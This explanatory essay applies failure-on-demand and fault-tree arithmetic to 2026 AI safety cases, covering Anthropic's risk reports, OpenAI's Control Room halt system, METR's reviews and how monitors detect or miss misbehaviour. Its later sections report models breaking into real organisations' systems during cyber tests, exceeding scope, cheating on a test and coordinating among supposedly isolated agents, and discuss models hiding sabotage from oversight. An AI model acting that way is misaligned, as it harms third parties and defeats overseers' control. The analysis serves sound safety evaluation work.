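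This method examines how different abilities interact, but its coarse bands cannot distinguish a barrier with a pfd of 0.5 from one with a pfd of 0.6. The evidence for the bow-tie's inputs probably can't support that distinction anyway. A band from 3% to 30% would cover almost the whole recalculated range and give readers a much better idea of how little anyone knows than an interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

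## How AI developers argued in 2026 that their safeguards would hold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also puts risks into bands, but labels most of the bands with words. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from *misaligned* models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity incidents led to the change.

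### Multiplying words

Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be *pervasive*, affecting most of what a model does, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nobody intervened, times the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm.

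| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | yes | low | likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | very unlikely | no separate grade | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | graded together with harm | low | likely |

This argument is structured like a probability calculation, but readers can't multiply "low" by "likely". They may also attach very different odds to each word, as Sherman Kent found with the phrase "serious possibility".

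Words like "likely" matter most when an argument depends on several steps. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop a model that was trying to do reversible harm from inside the company. It reasons that such a model would probably make several attempts, many of them would be monitored, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each of these four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is 41%, and if each is 95% likely, it is 81%. Two readers could therefore agree that every step is "likely" but disagree about whether the safeguards would probably work.

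Catching at least one of several attempts may also be harder than it sounds. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one in twenty. But if 10% is the chance that the monitor can recognise this type of attempt at all, it catches either all twenty or none, and the chance of catching any is still 10%.

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic treats the absence of observed sabotage as a sign that there is none, which is reasonable only if its models can't hide sabotage. An error in this claim could therefore be a common cause of failure for other parts of the argument. Suppose two other claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong for separate reasons, and there is a 5% chance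 that the models have covert capabilities, which would make both claims wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01), or about 6%, compared with 1% if covert capabilities are ignored.

Anthropic has had to correct some evidence about individual layers. In an April 2026 risk update, it clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also discovered an eleven-month gap in a chemical and biological weapons classifier, a program that screens requests. If a gap like that let through every request of some type for eleven months out of two years, the classifier's average pfd for those requests would be at least about 0.46, however well it had done in tests.

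### What a 35-second halt measures

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says the company combines four kinds of safeguard: it trains models to behave as intended, runs them in restricted environments called sandboxes, blocks some actions and monitors what the models do. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation.

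*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to halt research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and whenever it needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still permits that job. After an order to stop, the job can receive output for at most another 35 seconds, which is the most precise figure OpenAI gives. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

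Those 35 seconds start when the order arrives. A pfd also depends on whether anyone notices the harmful action, how long the decision takes and how quickly the harm happens. Suppose serious harm follows an alert after one hour on average, and is equally likely to occur in any minute until it does. The chance that it occurs within t minutes is then 1 − e^(−t/60).

| Time from alert to halt | Chance that the halt comes too late |
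|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 8% |
| 30 minutes 35 seconds | 40% |

The last row corresponds to a rule OpenAI announced in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. If staff use the whole 30 minutes, an instantaneous switch would hardly change the result.

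An automatic order would avoid that wait. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another AI model monitors all of OpenAI's most advanced training and can order a halt itself. OpenAI credits this monitor with catching an incident in September. That is evidence the monitor can work, but estimating its pfd would also require knowing how many incidents it missed.

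In the three-layer example, the hardware cut-off has its own sensor, so it can act when the monitor detects nothing. If the cut-off instead relied on the monitor's alarm, the two would form a chain with a pfd of 1 − (0.95 × 0.999), or about 0.051. With the reviewer still independent, the system's pfd would be 0.0051, about a thousand times the original 5 × 10⁻⁶. Even a perfect, instant switch would lower it only to 0.005, because the monitor's failures would remain.

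Control Room has features that should lower its own pfd. If the service breaks down, it refuses all requests, which stops the models instead of leaving them unsupervised. The check sits in the central software that runs the models, because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. OpenAI also looks continually for models running outside the system. But cutting off a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done, and may not stop a program it has already started.

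### Safety cases without an agreed standard

OpenAI wants its developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must nevertheless be linked to an approved safety case. Such an approval can mean much less than a nuclear inspector's, because the inspector has established methods for judging the evidence.

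Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before anyone knows what to audit. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

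In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, so it relies on more limited tests and on observing models in use. Models sometimes recognise a test, which can make the results overstate or understate how well they behave in use. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to rank the models, since those that scored better also tended to behave better in use. A ranking helps in choosing between models, but calculating a probability of failure on demand (pfd) requires the actual failure rate.

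OpenAI's evidence for its monitoring of long-running agents has a similar limitation. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence of improvement on those cases, but people already knew about all of them, so the test can't measure how often the safeguards miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

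Outside assessors may help. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo would do well to test detection first, because the claim that there have been no attempts depends on it, much as Anthropic's argument depends on its models lacking covert capabilities.

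### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

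A method that returns "low" regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's method would return "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low. If it would also return "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, then by Bayes' rule a "low" verdict reduces the reader's estimate only to 6.6%. If it would make that mistake 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 1.2%. METR's doubt about the method is therefore a reason to give the verdict less weight, even for a reader who agrees with it.

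The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions, and it does not seem to have published a separate reply. It did respond to METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the November report's conclusions and defended redacting the most important evidence, arguing that competitors could have used it.

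In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model having already been in use for weeks without a major incident, which is weak evidence about a model that waits for a good opportunity.

Two more reviews covered the risk that AI systems will automate research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

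### Test environments that were not isolated

Some of the incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating happened in test environments that its staff had believed were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

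The failed assumption was that the environment had no route out, and other protections depended on it. Anthropic ran these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. Claude's restraint was also weaker, because Claude had been given a reason to think its targets were imaginary. A fault tree with separate boxes for isolation, safeguards and the model's restraint would not have shown that one mistake could defeat all three.

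All four tests came from the same outside partner, so the incidents look more like one shared mistake than four independent failures. The mistake was also hard to find. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August.

Something similar had happened at OpenAI in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were not 1,200 independent trials, because each could use what the others had learned. In September, IT之家 reports, a configuration fault gave another OpenAI model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation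 of its most capable models for 11 days.

People disagree about how much misconfiguration was to blame for Anthropic's incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter. In a fault tree, the incidents sit above an AND gate, because they required both an open connection and a model that would use it.

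Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access for a test. Claude Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because there was no isolation to fail, better isolation alone would not explain or correct the model's behaviour.

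### Failures without a known number of demands

A failure rate calculated from Anthropic's four incidents depends on which of three possible denominators is used. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

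| Incidents | Transcripts | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 141,000 in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 9.2 million flagged for review | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 | 481 million in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 2,600 times the lowest. None of the rates is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), because nearly all of these transcripts probably contain no demand on the isolation. To estimate the isolation's pfd, Anthropic would have to count the times a model would have entered a real system if it could, including the times the isolation prevented it.

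In the British test, the model did something that a safeguard should have stopped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. This rate estimates the number of demands per run, not the chance that a safeguard fails. An analyst could use it for n in the formula for repeated demands, but only for similar tasks and the same model.

Incidents can refute a claimed failure rate even when the exact number of demands is unknown, because an upper limit is enough and is easier to establish. Suppose a developer claims that its isolation has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶ and can show that there were at most 10,000 demands. If the claim is true, the expected number of failures is at most 0.01, so the chance of seeing even one is at most about 1%, and a single incident is strong evidence that the claim is wrong. Four independent incidents would have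 a probability of at most about 4 in 10 billion, but if one misconfiguration caused all four, 1% is the fairer figure.

The count of failures is uncertain too. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but a search that misses 53% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude also reviewed the flagged transcripts, so the reviewer may have shared blind spots with the models under review. Here too, planted incidents would give a better estimate of how many the search misses.

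### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer did produce a small, carefully calculated probability of harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, point out that such a figure is really the probability of harm *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

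For example, take a claimed risk of 10⁻⁶, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of harm if it is. The sum is

(10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 100 times the claimed risk, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer improved the system until the claimed risk was 10⁻⁹, the total would fall by only 1%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total. The same arithmetic applies to doubt about whether a single device can be altered, but here the doubt covers the whole argument, including causes of failure that the analysts never thought of.

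A weakness of the formula is that someone has to choose the two numbers for a flawed argument, and their reasons may be flawed too. An argument can also be wrong by overstating the risk. Ord and colleagues are still right that if the chance of a mistake is far larger than the calculated risk, the calculated risk is a poor guide to the real one.

Judging by the 2026 reports, a 1% chance of a flaw looks much too low. METR thought Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been wrong about which environments were isolated. Anthropic also warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour), as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

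The formula also shows how METR could reject most of the argument and still accept its conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, but the models are so limited that the chance of catastrophe would then be only 0.1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. If a later model is capable enough to raise the 0.1% to 10%, while the safeguards and the argument stay the same, that possibility adds 5 percentage points. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models Anthropic had in July 2026, and Anthropic can't extend it to more capable ones without better evidence about its safeguards.

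### Is there a numerical limit for control loss?

The EU's AI Act sets no maximum probability of control loss, and no other law or company framework seems to set one either, although these rules are changing quickly. Most of the numbers in them serve other purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which help determine which models the rules cover but don't estimate how often a model's safeguards fail.

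A regulator could apply the US limit for reactor core damage, one in 10,000 per year, to loss of control of an AI system. A system that faced 100 demands a year would need a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁶ to meet it. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure, as it would for Sizewell B's two systems.

Even then, the developer would have to be very sure of its argument. A 1% chance that the argument is flawed, combined with a 1% yearly chance of losing control if it is, would use up the entire allowance of one in 10,000.
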